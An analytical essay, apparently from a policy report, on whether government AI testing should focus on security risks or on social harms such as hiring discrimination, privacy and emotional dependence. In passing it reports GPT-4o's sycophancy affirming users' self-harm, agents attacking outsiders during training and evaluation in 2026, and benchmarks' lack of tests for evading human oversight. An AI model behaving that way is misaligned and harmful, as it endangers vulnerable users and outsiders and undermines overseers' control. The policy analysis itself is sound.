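The participants were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasting. In earlier research, subject experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with strong records. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risks and rate the risks they work on may also be more worried than their colleagues. Nearly four fifths of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe.

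Different groups of people rated different risks. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 84 for weapons and cyber attacks and 100 for discrimination. A risk could score higher partly because its specialists are more pessimistic.

The severity scale counts both a cyber attack that costs $100 billion and a war that kills a million people as catastrophic, though Saeri and colleagues accept that thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. For discrimination, the top level is systemic oppression across the world, so thousands of unfair rejections would fall well below it, even if they were certain to happen. The scale therefore resembles Starr's societal measure of harm, and the catastrophe figures are unlikely to reflect repeated harm to individuals.

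No one can combine the figures into an overall chance of disaster either, because the risks are far from independent. An AI race, for example, could lead to both unsafe systems and more cyber attacks. Some risks also overlap by definition, since a model that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance that at least one occurred, but that calculation doesn't work for linked risks. The researchers did not estimate a joint probability, and they warn against inferring one.

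The experts' answers are also a year old, from before Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones and before the agent incidents of 2026. A repeat survey might produce higher figures for cyber attack and misalignment.

Even if a programme accepted the 21% estimate, that would not settle what to test. Spread evenly over five years, 21% is about 4.6% a year. In the worked example of how a programme might score its options, cyber attack needed a yearly probability above 3% to stay ahead of discrimination if other bodies handled most discrimination, and above 12% if nobody did. Because the expert figure lies between these thresholds, the choice would still depend on who else was working on discrimination. It would also depend on how much harm testing could prevent, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask about.

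An earlier survey, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), asked specialists to rate areas of technical research by their importance and by how much progress $10 million could achieve in two years. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks came near the top, as did cyber tests, but only three people rated the chemical-to-nuclear tests and only four rated the cyber tests. The survey also deliberately excluded sociotechnical work, so it cannot show that testing for weapons would be a better use of money than testing for social harms.

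I think the Delphi study is decent evidence that specialists consider several very different risks serious and do not agree on a short list confined to security. It is poor evidence for any particular percentage.

### Tests without victims, and victims without tests

Governments' best evidence on severe harms covers the early stages, before anyone is hurt. They know that a model can get through a simulated network, and they know a little about how much it helps a novice in a laboratory. They have to rely on judgement about whether somebody will use it for an attack and whether defenders will stop them. With common harms, the injury is often clear, and the dispute is over what caused it.

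More of the same evidence would do little to close either gap. A trial in which human attackers targeted a defended network with and without a model's help would add more to the evidence on cyberattacks than a fourth simulated network. For discrimination, testers would learn more by sending matched applications through a hiring tool that employers use than by listing more troubling cases, but they would need permission to do so.

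The gaps also make it easy to apply a double standard. A minister who funds tests only after proof of real victims would neglect biological weapons until it was too late. But a minister who accepts a worrying laboratory result for weapons while requiring proof of cause and effect for discrimination has favoured security before looking at the evidence.

The US centre's mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks", and which risks qualify depends on what counts as demonstrating one. If it is enough to show that a model has the relevant ability, cyber attack qualifies easily. Biology qualifies less clearly than either cyber attack or persuasion, which the mandate does not mention. Discrimination would qualify far more clearly than AI-assisted biological weapons if the test were whether people have already been harmed.

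## Who else tests for social harms, and what testing before release can show

The UK institute was trying to avoid duplicating other people's work well before Kyle told it not to focus on bias. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the renaming, lists avoiding duplication as one reason for its choice of risks. That reason supports a narrow remit only if other bodies do deal with social harms, which is partly true. Supporters of a narrow remit can also argue that testing a model before release is a poorer way to find social harms than to find security risks, and this is partly true as well.

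### What regulators can reach

Most regulators, the obvious bodies to deal with social harms, have powers over how people use a model but not over the model itself.

Data protection authorities come closest to examining the model itself. The law they enforce covers anyone who collects and uses personal data, which developers do when they train a model. It is less certain that the law applies to the finished model, which European authorities decide case by case. An authority can ask what data a developer used and whether the model reveals it. It can do much less about a chatbot that protects personal data but encourages a lonely user to depend on it.

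Equality law mainly binds employers, landlords and service providers, because they make the decisions that hurt people. A rejected applicant can bring a claim against the employer, but the employer may not know how the model works, and the model's developer usually made no decision about the applicant.

Lawmakers wrote online safety law largely for services where people share or search for content. Whether it covers a chatbot can depend on the chatbot's features. If it does, the regulator examines that service, not the underlying model, which many other companies may also have used to build products. Consumer law applies directly to a developer that sells a chatbot to the public and misleads customers about what the product does. It is harder to use against a developer that only supplies a model to other businesses, and enforcement usually begins after customers have complained.

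Discrimination by an employer is already illegal in Britain. However, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release, so they cannot demand a general-purpose model at that stage and test it for bias. The EU's AI Office can obtain models, but under its code the company first decides whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk.

### What companies and outside researchers report

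If regulators cannot test models, developers and academics might do it for them. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 248 later sources, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

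They scored the reporting on each subject from 0 to 3. A report got 0 if it mentioned no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers collected their sources. They searched for outside evaluations of each subject and kept only the peer-reviewed results, so a paper about bias was likely to describe its bias test properly. A company's release report covers many other subjects. The scores also measure how fully a source describes a test, not whether the test was good or the model was fair.

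Even so, the developers' reports score low on subjects that a government might hope to leave to them. In a sample of large developers, Google's reports averaged 2.0 on bias, OpenAI's 1.47 and Anthropic's 1.22. On privacy, their averages were 1.27, 0.47 and 0.11 respectively.

Reuel and colleagues also found that companies report less about bias than they used to. Meta, for example, gave detailed results for its early Llama models but only vague mentions for its most recent release in the study. Comparisons within a single company are better evidence of a decline than the averages for all developers, which are more erratic, partly because different companies release models in different quarters. The average for bias fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter.

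The bias average had already dropped to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, before Kyle's announcement and Trump's return to office. The timing therefore does not support the idea that the decline began because developers were following the government's priorities, as critics of the British renaming had feared they would. Politics may have contributed later. In one of ten interviews the researchers held in September 2025, someone from a commercial developer mentioned the political climate and said of bias, "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often go ahead only if they help the product or the business, "or if regulation forces us".

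Companies may be testing for bias without publishing the results, but a government cannot rely on work it cannot see. Outsiders' work is a more reliable substitute, but it has limits. Academics mostly test models after release, and they concentrate on popular models from the United States and China. The study left out effects that depend on how people use a model, so it does not show whether anyone adequately covers emotional dependence. It also does not compare social harms with security risks, because the researchers excluded joint evaluations by bodies such as the UK institute as out of scope.

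### What public benchmarks measure

The nearest study for that comparison is *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025). It sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code tells companies to consider. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to do this after comparing its judgements with those of human experts on 597 questions and finding good agreement. A question could count under more than one heading.

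| What the question tests | Questions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting false information as fact | 104,640 | 54% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 29% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.3% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.01% |
| Acting autonomously | 5 | Under 0.01% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
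| Copying or improving itself | 0 | 0% |

This seems at first to strongly support a security focus. Anyone can download tens of thousands of questions about bias, but a government would have to write its own questions to test whether a model can evade its operators.

But the counts depend heavily on which six benchmarks the researchers chose. One of them, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), is designed to test for bias and supplied 96.4% of the bias questions. Without it, about 2,000 bias questions would remain, between 1% and 2% of the questions in the other five benchmarks. The researchers left out SecureBio's biology test, although their own survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic use it. They also left out the WMDP benchmark, from which Amazon used 1,681 biology and chemistry questions, about a hundred times the 17 in the table. Public tests of dangerous knowledge therefore exist, but in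 specialised collections rather than in the general benchmarks that developers cite most often.

The large number of questions on false information is also misleading, because most come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions where any wrong answer counts as a false statement. Fewer than 800 come from TruthfulQA, which researchers designed to get models to repeat falsehoods. BBQ is a more careful test, but Prandi and colleagues note that it covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western point of view and does little to capture combinations such as race and sex.

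A government with money for one new test therefore has a better case for writing one about evading oversight than one about stereotypes. The many existing bias questions also weaken the objection that government testing for bias would cost too much. An institute that has an unreleased model on its computers could run BBQ and publish the score for little extra money. The developers' reports suggest that companies can't be relied on to do this every time. In the worked example of how a programme might rank risks, running such tests and publishing the scores is the part of the benefit that nobody else would provide.

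### From a test score to a hiring decision

A published bias score would be useful only if it showed something about how the model affects people. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) describes three layers of evaluation that help show what such a score leaves out. Capability evaluation tests what a system produces, human interaction evaluation studies people using it, and systemic impact evaluation looks for effects on wider society.

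If a developer finds that a language model does well on BBQ, which describes ambiguous situations and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes, that is little evidence of how the model will treat CVs when an employer uses it to score job applications. A model might decline to guess which of two strangers is bad at maths and still give lower marks to people who have taken several years off work, which would disadvantage many mothers.

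A more direct test would give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model scores women 2 points lower on average, and that men's and women's scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above the men's average, 50% of men and 42% of women get an interview, so a woman's chance is 84% of a man's. If the employer interviews only people who score at least 20 points above that average, 2.3% of men and 1.4% of women get an interview, so a woman's chance is 61% of a man's. The model is equally biased in both cases, but the employer chooses the cut-off, and the developer may never learn what it is.

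The inference can also fail at the next stage. If recruiters ignore the scores, a biased model does no harm, but if they overrule it only when they like the look of a candidate, they could make matters worse. An apparently fair model can also produce unfair results if the employer tells it to prefer recent graduates, because it will then mark down most older applicants. And if many employers use the same model, an applicant it scores poorly could be rejected by all of them.

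Reuel and colleagues accept this limit. They think a model's biased associations are a useful rough guide, but that linking them to discrimination in society requires evaluation beyond the model. The claim that model testing is poorly suited to hiring discrimination is therefore largely correct.

It is also largely correct about chemical weapons. The DualChem results stop at about the same distance from the harm:

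| Layer | Discrimination in hiring | Chemical attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | Stereotyped answers, or lower marks for matched applications | Correct answers to DualChem's written questions |
| What people do with it | Whether recruiters follow the model's scores | Chemistry graduates did better on written tasks with a model's help |
| What happens in the world | Who gets the job | Whether anyone makes and releases a weapon |

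Evaluators can test for some harms more directly than others. Researchers with an employer's permission can put matched applications through a working hiring tool and see who gets an interview, but nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a nerve agent. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that when it uses a safer task as a proxy, it must collect evidence that the proxy is appropriate. A proxy test before release may be the best evidence a government can get about weapons risks until somebody attempts an attack, whereas much better evidence about a hiring tool becomes available once employers start using it.

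This is a good reason to test for weapons knowledge before release and to spend most of the money for discrimination testing on products in use. A quick test for discrimination before release is still worthwhile, because it could prompt the developer to correct an obvious bias.

Other social harms vary in how easily testers can detect them from a model's answers. A leaked home address is visible in a single reply, and so is sycophancy. Yet according to Casper and Mindermann, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch how sycophantic GPT-4o was in April 2025, and the model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. A better test before release might have caught the sycophancy.

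Emotional dependence takes longer to appear, and observing users can be a better way to detect it than questioning a model. Casper and Mindermann cite a study of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which talk of attachment and dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on the problem. Evaluators can read public posts without an agreement with a developer and use them to decide what to investigate, though the posts can't prove that a chatbot made anyone dependent. Casper and Mindermann consider this kind of research on society-wide effects "greatly under-emphasized".

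### Whether safety is a property of the model

In March 2024, two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a more general argument against focusing on models in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They first argue that a model can lack the information needed to tell whether a request is harmful. Suppose someone asks it to write an email that tells the recipient about an urgent deadline and includes a link. The email is harmless if the link leads to a work document and criminal if it leads to a fake login page, but the model has no access to the page. A developer could not make the model refuse the criminal requests without also making it refuse ordinary office emails.

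They find the same pattern in biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be about biology in general. Disinformation is similar, because a campaigner can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Since the model lacks the information to tell good uses from bad, they conclude that the main defences against misuse should be placed where attackers use the output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

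They are less hostile to testing than the title suggests. They think any model can be misused, so evaluators should stop testing for that and find out what the best-equipped attackers can now do, to give defenders some warning. They also want third parties to lead this work, because a developer has a reason to avoid it. If it builds the most powerful hacking system it can from its own model, it may discover a danger that it cannot remove, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

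That is a fairly good argument for government testing of cyber capabilities. It gives much less support for excluding social harms on the grounds that they depend on context. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they say in "AI as Normal Technology" that their argument applies "less strongly" to failures such as bias and toxicity. They also think it makes sense to study the model for some kinds of false information, and mention an investigation in which most models often gave incorrect answers about an election. A minister who accepted their view could not easily use it to justify funding tests for misuse while dropping tests for bias.

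Some of their judgements are now out of date. They cited research which found that openly available models added little to the cybersecurity risk from automated vulnerability searches. Since then, frontier models have completed whole simulated attacks on their own, and the UK institute has found that downloadable models catch up within months. The email example still holds, because it depends on what information the model has, not on how capable it is. But an agent that breaks into a network has much more information about what it is doing than a model that writes one email.

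### The reply from people who test models

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed a few exceptions, such as training a model to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user plans to do with it.

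Models that anyone can download are a harder case for their view, because the developer cannot monitor how people use the copies or take them back. According to Casper and Mindermann, careful filtering of the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove afterwards. That safeguard is inside the model, and the developer has to apply it before release. Defences outside the model still help. If companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests, they may stop an attacker regardless of which model gave the advice.

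The UK institute's staff wrote in *Early lessons* that the science was too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe, and that factors outside the system affect the risk. They claimed more modest benefits, such as an independent check on what companies say, suggestions for better safeguards, and time for the government to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor want that last benefit too. The remaining disagreement is mostly about money, since money spent on making a model refuse dangerous requests can't be spent on email filters or DNA screening.

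The institute's plan for dividing its effort could also be used for social harms. The institute proposed to begin with automated tests that take a few days. Specialists would then examine worrying results more closely, and the most serious cases would lead to studies with human participants, which can take several weeks. Matched job applications would fit easily into the automated stage, and a large gap between the scores for men and women could justify a study of how recruiters respond to those scores.

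In later work, Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Institute, objects that trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands makes everything depend on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. This is a strong objection to relying on control of the models alone, but a weak one to testing them, because a hospital or power company can prepare better if it knows which attacks have recently become easier.

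Some evaluators have another reason to think that release is the wrong time to test. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that a company can endanger the public while it is still developing a model and using it internally. It recommended putting more emphasis on earlier tests, forecasts of the next model's abilities and monitoring inside the company, instead of more testing just before release. The incidents of 2026, in which agents attacked outsiders during training and evaluation, make that advice look sensible for hacking and loss of control. It would do little to prevent harms in hiring, because an unreleased model screens hardly any job applicants.
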